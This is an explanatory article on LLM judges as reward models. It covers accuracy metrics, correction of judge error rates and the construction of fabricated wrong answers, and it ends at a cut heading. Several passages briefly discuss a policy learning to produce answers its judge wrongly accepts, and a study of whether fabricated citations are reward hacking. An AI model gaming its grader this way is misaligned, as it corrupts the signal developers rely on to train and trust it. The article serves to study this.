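# Generative reward models as judges of answers: how well they separate correct from fabricated answers, and what the measurements show

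## What a generative judge does and how a verification set tests it

A generative reward model, or LLM judge, is a language model that grades other models' answers. It reads a question, a candidate answer and usually a reference answer (the answer on record as correct), then writes a verdict of correct or incorrect. Developers use these judges to score benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions on which they compare models, and to supply rewards in reinforcement learning. There, the model in training, called the policy, attempts a problem many times, and the training procedure makes the rewarded attempts more likely. A judge's errors distort benchmark scores and reinforce wrong answers in training, so developers test the judges too. They usually use a verification set, which contains questions, reference answers and candidate answers, with each candidate labeled correct or incorrect.

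The judge is a function r(x, a, y) of a question x, a reference answer a and a candidate answer y. It returns 1 if it accepts the candidate and 0 if it rejects it. The notation comes from *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025). The paper's grading prompt gives the model the question, the reference and the last line of the candidate solution. The model must output YES if the final answer matches the reference, and NO if it does not or if the solution is unclear or incomplete. A judge set up this way does not have to solve the problem, and it cannot grade the steps that led to the answer because it is not shown them.

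### From a prompt to a verdict

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every possible token. The simplest judge needs only one of these steps. Its prompt ends with a question like "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and its score is the probability of "Yes" as the next token. A developer can use that number as a graded reward or reduce it to a yes or no, and Su and colleagues tried both.

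A generative judge instead writes out a check of the answer before giving its verdict. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds of judge in *Generative Verifiers*, and one of their examples shows how a written check can help. The problem is to find what percentage of her working time Carol spent editing a song, if she spent 4 hours writing it, half as long recording it and 90 minutes editing it. The candidate solution gets the total right, 7.5 hours, but then divides 90 by 7.5 and answers 12%. A verifier that only outputs a score gave this solution a 0.84 probability of being correct. The generative judge wrote that the editing time should be in hours, calculated 1.5 / 7.5 = 20%, and gave a score of 0.25. Because written checks can also contain mistakes, Zhang and colleagues sampled 32 per solution and averaged the probability of a "Yes" verdict.

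"Generative Verifiers: Reward Modeling as Next-Token Prediction" is the usual starting point for the generative approach. When a generative judge chose among several attempts by Gemini 1.0 Pro, the share of grade-school maths problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. The models are long out of date, but the paper's two ways of reading a verdict are still in use.

### Neighbouring kinds of grader

A rule-based verifier is an ordinary program that extracts the final answer, puts it in a standard form and compares it with the reference by string matching, a numerical tolerance or symbolic algebra. *AutoVerifier* (2026) adds a tool-augmented kind, which runs a computation or converts units before comparing.

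Developers build a discriminative verifier by training a language model to classify solutions as correct or incorrect. It outputs a number between 0 and 1 and no text. A scalar reward model also outputs one number, but it learns mostly from preferences between pairs of answers, so a high score means that people would probably like the answer. No value on that scale marks the point where answers become correct.

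A generative judge may be specially trained or simply prompted. Zhang and colleagues use "LLM-as-a-Judge" only for an off-the-shelf model with a grading prompt, and in 2024 their trained judges beat a larger prompted one. That gap has since narrowed, at least for comparing answers with a reference. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B, a general model with no special training as a judge, agreed with the labels of a mathematical verification set 95.24% of the time.

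Whether the judge sees a reference answer matters more than any of the above. Zhang and colleagues gave their judge no reference at test time. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also gives its judge only the question and the response, and computes the reward from the scores of the "Yes" and "No" tokens. Su and colleagues argue that judging without a reference is as hard as finding the first mistake in a solution, whereas a judge with a reference mostly has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

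In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) measured how much reasoning and reference answers help small judges. On JudgeBench, a test in which the judge must pick the correct answer out of two, Qwen3.5-4B scored 65.6% when it gave its verdict at once and 84.0% when it could reason first. Kev-4B, a model of the same size that outputs probabilities instead of text, went from 66.6% to 88.0% when it had a reference answer to compare with. So a reference helped a small judge at least as much as reasoning did. However, GPT-5.6, a much stronger model, wrote the references and so did the hard part of the work.

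### Why developers use judges instead of rules

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) first used programs to grade answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, traces the term RLVR to the Tülu 3 training recipe and its popularity to the model DeepSeek-R1. A program takes little compute to run and seems hard to fool, but one that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2". According to a study led by Huang and cited in the survey, rule-based verifiers for mathematics are almost never wrong when they accept an answer, but they reject 7 to 14% of correct answers. On general science questions, they reject 42 to 65% of correct answers.

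Free-form answers are harder to check with rules. In a large collection of exam questions, Su and colleagues found that only 60.3% of the mathematical questions and 45.4% of those across many subjects had a single numerical answer that rules could check. Their reference answers in school mathematics averaged between 34 and 54 words, compared with one word in the benchmark GSM8K.

Their remedy was a reference-based judge for any subject. They had a 72-billion-parameter model grade a policy's answers during training, then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 160,000 of its verdicts. Policies trained on the smaller model's yes-or-no verdicts scored 63.0% in mathematics and 28.1% across subjects, compared with 58.5% and 26.3% for a rule-based reward. With 100,000 training questions the gap was much wider, at 65.0% against 51.7% in mathematics and 35.0% against 16.9% across subjects.

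That result has two limitations. The rule was crude because it only checked whether the answer contained the reference text, which will seldom be the case when the reference is thirty words or longer. Also, the small judge had been trained on verdicts from the same 72-billion-parameter model that graded the final test, so some of the gain may come from the policy learning to produce answers that this particular model accepts. Su and colleagues checked the large model against GPT-4o and found close agreement (a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, above 0.86), but they checked it on answers in general, rather than on answers from a policy that had learnt what its judge accepts.

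Benchmark designers have the same problem with varied answers, and many use several kinds of grader. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses exact matching for one question set, a symbolic checker for mathematics, test cases for code, and a Llama judge for trivia, science and medicine. Different judges can agree closely in this role. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 504 of 1,116 responses and GPT-5.5 accepted 505, and they disagreed on only one response. Such agreement suggests that the choice of judge matters little, but it is weaker evidence that the verdicts are right, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges provide about as much information as two independent votes.

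### How a verdict changes the policy

The usual training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes a group of answers to one question, the judge gives each a 1 or a 0, and the method turns each reward into an "advantage" by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Training then makes every token more likely in answers with a positive advantage and less likely in answers with a negative one. If the policy writes eight answers and the judge accepts only the two correct ones, the mean is 0.25, each accepted answer gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each of the others gets about −0.58. If the judge also accepts one wrong answer, that answer's advantage rises from −0.58 to +1.29, and the advantage of each correct answer falls from +1.73 to the same value. If the judge accepts all eight or rejects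 all eight, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. The method has no other source of information about correctness, and as Gupta and Joshi point out, it amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including wrong answers.

### A small verification set

Carol's song will do for an example. The reference answer is 20%, and the set has three candidates.

| Candidate answer | What it is | Label |
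|---|---|---|
| One fifth of her working time. | Correct answer in other words | Correct |
| Writing and recording take 6 hours, and 1.5 / 6 = 25%. | Fabricated answer: wrong on purpose, but plausible | Incorrect |
| Let me work through this step by step. | Contentless answer | Incorrect |

Suppose a judge accepts the first two and rejects the third. Four figures describe how it did:

- **Recall** is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. There is one correct answer and the judge accepted it, so recall is 1.
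- **The false-positive rate** is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, here one of two, or 0.5.
- **Precision** is the share of accepted answers that are correct, again one of two. Precision depends on the mix of right and wrong answers in the set as well as on the judge.
- **Balanced accuracy** is the average of recall and the share of wrong answers rejected: (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75.

Balanced accuracy is used because plain accuracy can be high even when a grader doesn't separate correct answers from incorrect ones. A program that looks for the string "20%" rejects all three candidates. It is right about two of them, so its accuracy is 67%, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as for a judge that accepts everything or flips a coin.

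Balanced accuracy also indicates how much learning signal a judge provides in training. Gupta and Joshi show that if a judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers equals recall minus the false-positive rate. Balanced accuracy is half of that difference plus one half, so a judge with a balanced accuracy of 0.75 provides half the learning signal of a perfect judge, and a judge at 0.5 provides none. The assumption about errors is strong, and it fails when they also depend on some feature of the answer, such as an opening phrase, that the policy can learn to produce.

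Published results show why a single number is not enough to describe a grader's accuracy. Gupta and Joshi cite a study led by Cai that used MATH-500, a set of competition problems with short answers. A rule-based verifier rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while an LLM judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Their balanced accuracies were about 0.95 and 0.75, so a rule-based program can grade much better than an LLM judge when answers are short and regular. LLM judges can also be very accurate. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested six on 1,000 of a policy's own answers, half of them right and half wrong, and found balanced accuracies from 0.933 to 0.988. One of the best judges, at 0.985, was limited to 16 tokens of output, while the lowest-scoring judge was allowed 2,048. These were different models with different training,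 but a judge can evidently match an answer to a reference without writing much.

All of these rates depend on the labels being correct. *StudyBench* (2026) grades answers with rules first and sends those the rules reject to an LLM judge. The rules accepted 739 of 6,720 answers and the judge accepted another 1,753, which gives the rules a recall of 739 / 2,492, or 29.65%. Their precision of 1 is an assumption, because the judge never checked the 739 answers they accepted. The recall figure also depends on the judge being right about all 1,753 answers it accepted. *StudyBench* cautiously uses only the rules as a training reward and keeps the judge for the leaderboard.

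The choice of wrong answers matters just as much. The same judge can have very different false-positive rates on contentless answers and on near misses, and its rate on near misses can also vary greatly with how they were made.

### Picking the better of two

Many tests of judges use a task that is easier to score, in which the judge sees two answers and says which is better. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of this kind for correctness. Its 350 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, come from hard questions that GPT-4o answered several times and got right only some of the time. Judges often favour whichever answer comes first, so each judge saw every pair in both orders and got no credit for a pair if it contradicted itself. In 2024 GPT-4o with a plain prompt scored 50.86%. By November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning scored 94.7%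 in Subramanian's comparison, which is a little more lenient because it averages over the two orders.

A high score on pairs does not guarantee accuracy on single answers, because every pair contains a correct answer, while an answer judged alone may be wrong. Suppose a judge scores the correct answer in every pair at 0.9 and the wrong one at 0.7. It gets every pair right, but if it judges each answer separately and accepts anything above 0.5, it accepts all of them, for a false-positive rate of 100%. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) lets its judge declare no preference, since both answers may be equally correct or equally wrong, but that option does not show which of these is the case.

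Pairwise judging has an advantage over scoring answers singly when the task is to choose between them. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested the same GPT-5 judge both ways on 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers. Direct comparison reduced the share of tied pairs from 59.8% to 3.9% and, with a tie counted as half right, raised agreement with the reference preferences from 60.5% to 80.6%. Those preferences record overall quality and not correctness, but *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in code and mathematics, where choosing a model's final answer by pairwise comparison solved up to 10% more problems than scoring each attempt alone. The paper's explanation is that a model scoring answers in isolation has no fixed scale and gives plausible wrong solutions marks that are too high.

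That weakness is a reason to test single-answer judging directly, because giving each answer a reward of 0 or 1 depends on it. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) also favors judging single answers, because choosing between two makes judging a multiple-choice question and introduces the biases of that format. Some developers use both formats, depending on the task. The training recipe in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses model-based verifiers to check answers to science and mathematics questions, where they beat a standard rule-based checker by 2.0% on average. For tasks with no verifiable answer, it uses a generative judge to compare each response with a fixed one.

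## What an accuracy figure hides: a judge of fabricated citations

Language models often cite works that do not exist. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) examines whether training makes this worse, using 40,840 citations collected from twelve open-weight models' answers to 900 questions on law, medicine and other academic fields. An LLM judge did most of the checking. The preregistered plan required the judge to agree with hand-checked labels at least 90% of the time. The judge reached 96%, but one that called every citation real would have scored 88% on the same test.

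### Two checks of one judge

A program first looked up each citation in databases such as Crossref and PubMed. It found 21.7% of them, which counted as real without further checks. The other 31,980 went to the judge, a language model that could search the web up to three times before answering "real", "fabricated" or "unverifiable". A citation counted as real if its only error was a misspelt author, but as fabricated if it gave a real title with another paper's authors. Because the judge had to decide whether the cited work exists, it had no reference answer to compare with, so its error rates are a poor guide to those of judges that have one. The problems in measuring error rates are the same for both kinds of judge.

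The 96% came from a pilot check of 50 citations, of which 44 were real and six were fabricated. The database lookup and the judge together got 48 right, only four more than always answering "real" would have. Naboulsi reports an exact test of this difference with p = 0.125, so it could be due to chance. That p-value is possible only if the lookup and judge got all 44 real citations right and caught four of the six fabrications, which gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.83. With only six fabrications, the 95% confidence interval for the share caught runs from about 30% to 90%.

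For a second check, Naboulsi labeled 150 citations from the main study without seeing the judge's verdicts. This sample contained many more fabrications. It came from four groups of citations, which the accuracy figure weights to represent the whole collection. Weighted accuracy was 0.719, against 0.546 for always answering "real". Although this score is lower than the first, it is much better evidence that the judge works, because the judge beat the constant answer by 17 points instead of eight, and on a larger sample (p = 0.00006). The lower score does not show that the judge got worse, since the citations came from different models and the labeling was stricter.

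Of the 73 citations labeled as fabricated, the system caught 57, for a recall on fabrications of 0.781. It also called 73 citations fabricated in total, so its precision on fabrications was 0.781 too. (Recall here counts fabrications caught, whereas for a judge of answers it counts correct answers accepted.)

Of 60 citations that the judge called fabricated, 12 were not, but when it overruled the database lookup and called a citation real, it was wrong in only 2 of 45 cases. The higher error rate for "fabricated" verdicts is surprising because the prompt told the judge to give that verdict only with positive evidence. The worst results came from the step that bypassed the judge. Of 20 citations that the database lookup had passed as real, eight were fabricated, which was half of the 16 fabrications that the whole system missed. Naboulsi then had the judge examine 6,852 citations that the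 lookup had passed, and it called 26.8% of them fabricated. Among answers that cited anything, the measured share with at least one fabricated citation rose from 50.6% to 56.3%.

One person wrote all the labels, so the study cannot show how often a second reader would have disagreed with them.

### The same judge on harder questions

Many verification sets, including VerifyBench-Hard, have skewed labels, so a judge's accuracy is always worth comparing with the score it would get by giving every answer the same verdict. On a set with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, that score is 50%. But the answers a judge grades in use are seldom balanced, and its precision depends on the proportion that are correct.

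A judge with a recall of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 scores 95% on a balanced set. If it grades 1,000 answers from a policy that is right 10% of the time, it accepts 95 of the 100 correct answers and 45 of the 900 wrong ones. It therefore accepts 140 answers, or 14%, and only 68% of those are correct. If the policy is right 2% of the time, the judge accepts 19 correct answers and 49 wrong ones, and its precision is 28%.

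| Answers that are correct | Answers accepted | Precision | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 95% | 95% | 0.90 |
| 10% | 14% | 68% | 95% | 0.76 |
| 2% | 6.8% | 28% | 95% | 0.41 |

Accuracy stays at 95% in every row because this judge rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. Recall minus the false-positive rate is also constant, at 0.90, so by that measure the judge gives the same learning signal in every row. In the last row, though, nearly three-quarters of the answers it rewards are wrong.

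Suppose the policy being trained writes eight answers to a question it cannot solve. A perfect judge would reject all eight, so the policy would learn nothing from them. If this judge's errors are independent, it accepts at least one of the eight with probability 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. When it does, training reinforces a wrong answer, and no correct answer in the group offsets it.

### Recovering the true pass rate

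If the judge's error rates are known, simple algebra gives the true pass rate. Let θ be the share of answers that are correct, R the judge's recall and F its false-positive rate. The share of answers that the judge accepts is

p = Rθ + F(1 − θ),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p − F) / (R − F).

For the policy above, the formula gives (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.10, which is the correct value. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposed it for LLM judges, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in the form used here.

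Lee and colleagues also show that uncorrected scores are too high for weak models and too low for strong ones. The score matches the true accuracy θ only when θ = F / (F + 1 − R), where R is the share of correct answers the judge accepts and F is the share of wrong answers it accepts. In their example, the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so the two match at 75%. With this judge, a model that gets everything wrong still scores 30%, and a ten-point improvement in true accuracy raises the score by only six points.

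The denominator R − F is again the learning signal, which statisticians call Youden's J. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing judges by J or by balanced accuracy, which ranks them in the same order, because accuracy, precision and the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) all change with the mix of right and wrong answers. A small J makes the correction sensitive to errors in p or F, because the formula divides those errors by J.

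*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to GPT-5.4's judgments of whether two points from different reviews were similar, for 65,704 pairs. On 164 pairs with known labels, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched three of 94 dissimilar ones. The confidence intervals allow for uncertainty in both error rates and for differences between papers. As the paper states, they still assume that the error rates are the same across all 65,704 pairs.

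The formula can also give an obviously wrong estimate. If the judge above accepts only 4% of a policy's answers, the estimate is −1%, because the judge's false-positive rate predicts more acceptances than that even for a policy that is always wrong. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a similar case with a judge that looked for failures by agents handling transactions. The judge recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns and reported no failures in the main batch. When the reported rate is zero, the formula returns zero or less whatever the judge's recall, so only human labels could show how many failures there were.

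### When the error rates change

More seriously, the formula can give a believable but wrong answer. Suppose the judge's false-positive rate is 0.05 on the verification set but 0.15 on the policy's own answers, perhaps because the policy's mistakes are more convincing. If 100 of the policy's 1,000 answers are correct, the judge accepts 95 correct answers and 135 wrong ones, or 23% of the total. The formula, still using 0.05, gives (0.23 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 20%, twice the true pass rate. The error can't be detected from the verdicts alone, because a policy with a true pass rate of 20% and a judge with a false-positive rate of 0.05 would also produce 23%.

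Lee and colleagues prove that the correction still works when the share of correct answers changes, provided that the judge's verdicts depend only on whether an answer is correct. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when the verdicts also depend on which model wrote the answer, using answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad exam benchmark. In mathematics, the judge Gemma 4 31B separated right from wrong answers about equally well for both models, with a J of 0.64 for Gemma 3 and 0.67 for Qwen. In biology, its J was 0.18 for Gemma 3 and 0.53 for Qwen. Mistral Large, a judge from another developer, showed the same pattern, with values of 0.09 and 0.38, so the difference is not only due to Gemma judging Gemma.

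Using one set of error rates for both models can then put the wrong model ahead, with a confidence interval that excludes the true value. Fiedler found such a reversal in the MMLU-Pro data. In simulations with a weak judge (a J of 0.3 for one model), the shared correction did worse than no correction once J differed by 0.3 between the two models. Raw scores can also put the wrong model ahead. In mathematics, the two models were within 0.3 points of each other, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts put the worse one 4.6 points ahead.

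Error rates can also shift within one study. In Naboulsi's pilot, 4.3% of the citations that the database lookup passed as real were wrong, under the registered limit of 8%. In the main study, the rate was 40%, on a sample of 20. This rate is one minus precision, so it may have risen partly because there were more fabrications to miss, but either way the pilot rate did not predict the main study's.

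The judge also changed partway through the run. After the first 16,500 citations, the share it called fabricated rose from 36.9% to 49.1%, although the mix of models, questions and prompts barely changed. For questions about well-known works, the share it called real fell from 66.2% to 54.9%. The judge had begun to search less. It later searched as much as before, but its verdicts did not return to their earlier pattern, and the cause is unknown. Applying error rates measured on the early citations to the later ones would have overestimated fabrication.

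A safer method is to label a sample of the answers being graded. PPI++ starts with the share of correct answers in that sample, then adjusts it by a multiple of the difference between the judge's acceptance rates on all the answers and on the sample. In Fiedler's simulations, its confidence intervals stayed reliable even when the judge treated the two models differently. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found methods of this kind more precise than the 1978 formula. This method requires new human labels for every model, and in reinforcement learning those labels go out of date because the policy changes at every step.

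### What Cohen's kappa adds

Many papers report Cohen's kappa next to accuracy. It compares the observed agreement between two graders, pₒ, with the agreement pₑ that they would reach by chance if each kept the same proportion of verdicts but assigned them at random:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

In the pilot check of citations, a judge that always answered "real" would agree with the labels 88% of the time, but the agreement expected by chance would also be 88%. Its kappa would therefore be zero, showing that it does no better than chance.

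In *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ramos, Alves and Martins, 2026), the small model Qwen3-4B supplies training rewards by comparing each response with a reference. On a balanced sample of 250 responses, it agreed with human annotators 84.8% of the time. Chance agreement on such a sample is 50%, so kappa is (0.848 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.696, a typical value for a judge that supplies training rewards. The reported false-positive rate is 14.4%, and the judge rejected 16.0% of correct responses.

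But kappa depends on the mix of correct and incorrect answers. If those two error rates stayed the same but only 10% of responses were correct, agreement would hardly change, at 85.4%, while kappa would fall to 0.46. In the table above, kappa likewise drops from 0.90 to 0.41 even though the judge's behaviour never changes. A low kappa on a skewed set may therefore reflect the set more than the judge, and comparing kappas from sets with different mixes is misleading.

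Kappa also treats both kinds of error alike. On a balanced set, a judge that rejects 30% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones has a kappa of 0.70. So does a judge that accepts every correct answer and 30% of the wrong ones. If the two were used to assign rewards, only the second judge would reinforce wrong answers.

A high kappa between two judges may partly reflect shared mistakes. Ramos and colleagues also compared Qwen3-4B with two larger models, on 10,000 examples each. Qwen3-4B agreed with Qwen3-32B 91.6% of the time (κ = 0.832) and with Gemma-3-27B 87.0% of the time (κ = 0.740). It agreed with Qwen3-32B more often than with people, by more than sampling error explains. Ramos and colleagues take these results as support for the reward, but only the human comparison tests whether the verdicts are right.

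### Which way judges err

Since accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a correct one have different effects, a test should report them separately. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models as judges on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general reasoning. For each verdict, the judge saw a question, a reference and a solution written by Qwen2.5-32B or LLaMA-3.1-8B (which was also one of the judges). Each judge gave 64,824 verdicts in each setting. The best, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time when limited to ten tokens of output. For the top three judges, 60 to 65% of the errors came from accepting wrong answers.

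That split understates how lenient the judges were if most of the solutions were correct. With an error rate of 10.45%, about 6.5% of all verdicts accepted a wrong answer and about 4% rejected a correct one. If a quarter of the solutions were wrong, the judges accepted about 26% of the wrong solutions and rejected only 5% of the correct ones. If half were wrong, those rates would be 13% and 8%. The two models that wrote the solutions solved 95% and 82% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, so wrong answers were probably a minority overall.

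However, some of these "wrong" answers may have been right. A program labelled each solution by extracting its final answer and comparing it with the reference, and it marked the solution as incorrect if it could not extract an answer. A judge that read such a solution properly and accepted it would be charged with a false positive. The scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, may reflect this problem. The strongest judges, including three sizes of Qwen3, Phi-4 and Phi-4's reasoning versions, all scored between 79.2% and 79.7% when they could reason at length. Faulty labels would produce the same narrow ceiling. Laddha and colleagues attribute the low scores to the common sense that the questions require, but the judges could see the correct option. The finding that judges lean towards acceptance is plausible, but the exact split is uncertain.

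The direction of error also depends on the prompt, at least for weaker judges. When LLaMA-3.1-8B was instructed to be lenient, its accuracy fell from 86.8% to 76.6% because it began to accept wrong answers with plausible reasoning. When Phi-4-mini was instructed to be strict, its accuracy fell by 11.9 points in the setting with long reasoning because it rejected correct answers. The accuracy of Qwen3-14B, limited to ten tokens, hardly changed under any of the six sets of instructions. Anyone who changes the prompt for a judge like LLaMA-3.1-8B needs to measure both error rates again before correcting its scores.

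### How many wrong answers a test needs

A judge that makes no mistakes on a test may still make mistakes in use. If its true false-positive rate is F, the chance that it rejects all of n independent wrong answers is (1 − F)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for F gives a 95% upper confidence limit of roughly 3 / n. A judge that accepts none of 200 wrong answers could therefore have a false-positive rate of about 1.5%.

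Even a false-positive rate of 1.5% matters when correct answers are rare. A judge with that rate and a recall of 0.95 would have a precision of only 56% when grading a policy that is right 2% of the time. Lowering the upper limit on the false-positive rate to 0.1% takes about 3,000 wrong answers with none accepted. Even then, the limit covers only wrong answers like those in the test, so testing 3,000 arithmetic errors shows little about how the judge treats an empty response.

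A few errors leave a wide range as well. GPT-5.4's three false matches among 94 dissimilar pairs are a rate of 3.2%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 9%. This uncertainty carries over into any corrected pass rate. If the number of graded answers is very large, the variance that Lee and colleagues derive for the estimate reduces to

[(1 − θ)² F(1 − F) / m₀ + θ² R(1 − R) / m₁] / (R − F)²,

where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct answers with human labels. For the judge with a recall of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, testing on 100 answers of each kind puts a true pass rate of 10% within about 4.3 points either way. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the wrong answers, because the policy produces so many of them. Lee and colleagues therefore label a small pilot sample first and use it to decide how to divide the rest. In this example, 180 wrong answers and 20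 correct ones would narrow the margin to about 3.4 points for the same 200 labels.

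## How fabricated wrong answers are made, and whether they stand in for real mistakes

Labeling 3,000 wrong answers by hand is slow, so many developers have a language model write wrong answers instead. They take a question with a known answer, use that answer as the correct item, and ask the model for one or more wrong ones. Nobody has to read these answers to label them, because the developers asked for them to be wrong. The developers can also choose which kinds of mistake to test. But a judge that rejects the fabricated answers may still accept the mistakes a policy makes during training.

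### The recipe

*Cooper* (2025), a method that trains a policy and its reward model together, includes a typical prompt for writing wrong answers. The prompt gives a model a math problem and a correct solution, and instructs it to write a solution of similar length that seems to solve the problem but uses wrong reasoning throughout and reaches a wrong result. Real mistakes are often much narrower, like the mix-up of minutes and hours in the solution to Carol's problem. A judge that rejects solutions with errors throughout may well miss a single slip like that.

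Models do not always write the mistake they were asked for, so the next step is to filter. *RankJudge* (2026) builds pairs of conversations in which one contains a flaw at a chosen turn. A program picks the type of flaw, the turn and the reference documents, and a model outlines both conversations and then writes them. A verifier model checks the outlines against the intended flaw, the conversations against the outlines, and the claims for grounding. *RankJudge* discards any pair that fails a check. Automatic filtering is reasonable here because the verifier is told where the flaw should be, which makes its task easier than the tested judges' task. But filtering may also make the test easier, because the verifier is most likely to pass flaws it can detect.

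There are several ways to fabricate a wrong answer to a question such as "Who breaks a tie in the US Senate?", where the reference answer is "The vice president casts the deciding vote."

| Method | Fabricated answer |
|---|---|
| Swap an entity | The Speaker of the House casts the deciding vote. |
| Invent a plausible alternative | The bill goes back to committee, which has a week to amend it. |
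| Damage the answer by degrees | Mild: The vice president, who votes on every bill, casts the deciding vote. Severe: The Speaker, who votes on every bill, casts the deciding vote. |
| Invert the meaning | The vice president may not vote to break a tie. |

Swapping is the easiest to automate, and it leaves the style of the answer alone. But the wrong answer then differs from the reference in one place, so a judge that sees both can find the error by comparing them word by word. An invented alternative is closer to what a model might write when it does not know the answer, and harder to control. Damage by degrees tests whether a graded score falls as the answer gets worse. (A developer can also leave the answer alone and swap the reference, which tests whether the judge follows a reference that it believes to be false.)

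Inverting an answer keeps its topic and most of its words, so a judge has to read for meaning. Small judges can do badly at this. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, took 500 medical conversations, each with one criterion written by clinicians. For each conversation, they had Mistral-7B write one response that met the criterion and another that violated it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict as expected in only 37.7% of 493 valid pairs. Some of the failures may be due to faulty responses from Mistral, since it is a weak writer by current standards and the pairs had only a qualitative check.

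### Correct answers copied from the reference

In the simplest version of the recipe, the correct item is the reference answer itself, so the judge sees the same text as both the reference and the candidate. A program that only checks whether the two strings match would get 100% accuracy on this test, even though it would reject correct answers that are worded differently from the reference.

A test set whose correct answers are exact copies of the reference measures the false-positive rate and almost nothing else. Suppose a judge accepts exact copies and rejects all wrong answers, but also rejects 30% of correct answers that are worded differently. On this test, its recall and its J (recall minus the false-positive rate) would both be 1. In training, where a policy seldom reproduces a reference word for word, the judge's J would be close to 0.7. Long references widen this gap because there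 are more ways to reword them.

Adding paraphrases fixes part of the problem. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026), a technical report on training a model to write long-term memories, describes a check on its reward judge. For each item, the judge scores five synthetic answers: the reference, a paraphrase, a partial answer, a wrong answer that represents a real kind of failure, and a refusal. The reference and the paraphrase should get full credit, the partial answer some, and the other two none. In a pilot, faithful paraphrases averaged 0.90. That could mean the judge deducts a little from every paraphrase or rejects one in ten outright, and a policy trained on its scores would learn different things in each case.

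The check is meant to find bad test items as well as bad verdicts. If developers discard items the judge ranks in the wrong order, the rewards become cleaner, but developers can no longer use the remaining items to measure how often the judge fails. The report lists a random human audit and tests of the judge's sensitivity to its prompt as future work.

Paraphrases written by a model tend to stay close to the original. A policy may give a correct answer in different units, as an unsimplified expression or at the end of a long derivation, and a judge's recall on close paraphrases is weak evidence of how often it would accept such answers.

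### Wrong answers that turn out to be right

A fabricated answer can contain an error and still answer the question correctly. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) built sets of five answers that get progressively worse, from A0 (a paraphrase of the reference) to A4. Their main example uses the question "Who did the United States win its independence from?" and a reference passage about Independence Day. A1 dates the Declaration of Independence to August 5, A2 dates it to 1781, and A3 calls the holiday an unofficial event. All three still say that the colonies were no longer under British rule, so they answer the question correctly. Only A4, which changes British rule to Spanish rule, gets it wrong.

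Gharsallah and colleagues acknowledge this problem for a different question, the one about ties in the Senate, where the changes left the core fact intact. They do not know how common such cases are. Their pipeline starts from encyclopedia passages of 250 to 700 characters. The answer may take up only a few words of a passage, so much of the text can be changed without affecting it.

Mislabeled items matter most for good judges. If a share w of the "wrong" answers is in fact right, a judge with recall R and false-positive rate F will appear to have a false-positive rate of

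(1 − w)F + wR.

If 5% of the answers labelled wrong are actually correct, a judge that accepts 95% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones will appear to accept 6.7% of wrong answers, more than three times the real figure. A judge that is too strict looks better on the same items, because it rejects many of the mislabelled correct answers.

Labels can also be wrong when an error has to pass through another model, because that model may not repeat it. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tests judges on answers that a model writes from supplied documents, and plants false claims for the model to pick up. Some answers repeat the claim, while others point out a conflict, decline to answer or give the original fact from memory. The paper therefore labels each answer by whether it adopted the false claim, not by whether one was planted. The judges still flagged 209 answers that had avoided the false claim,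 and 176 of those noted the conflict or declined to answer. It is debatable whether these are false alarms, since an answer that declines contains no false claim but is not correct either.

### Clues in the style

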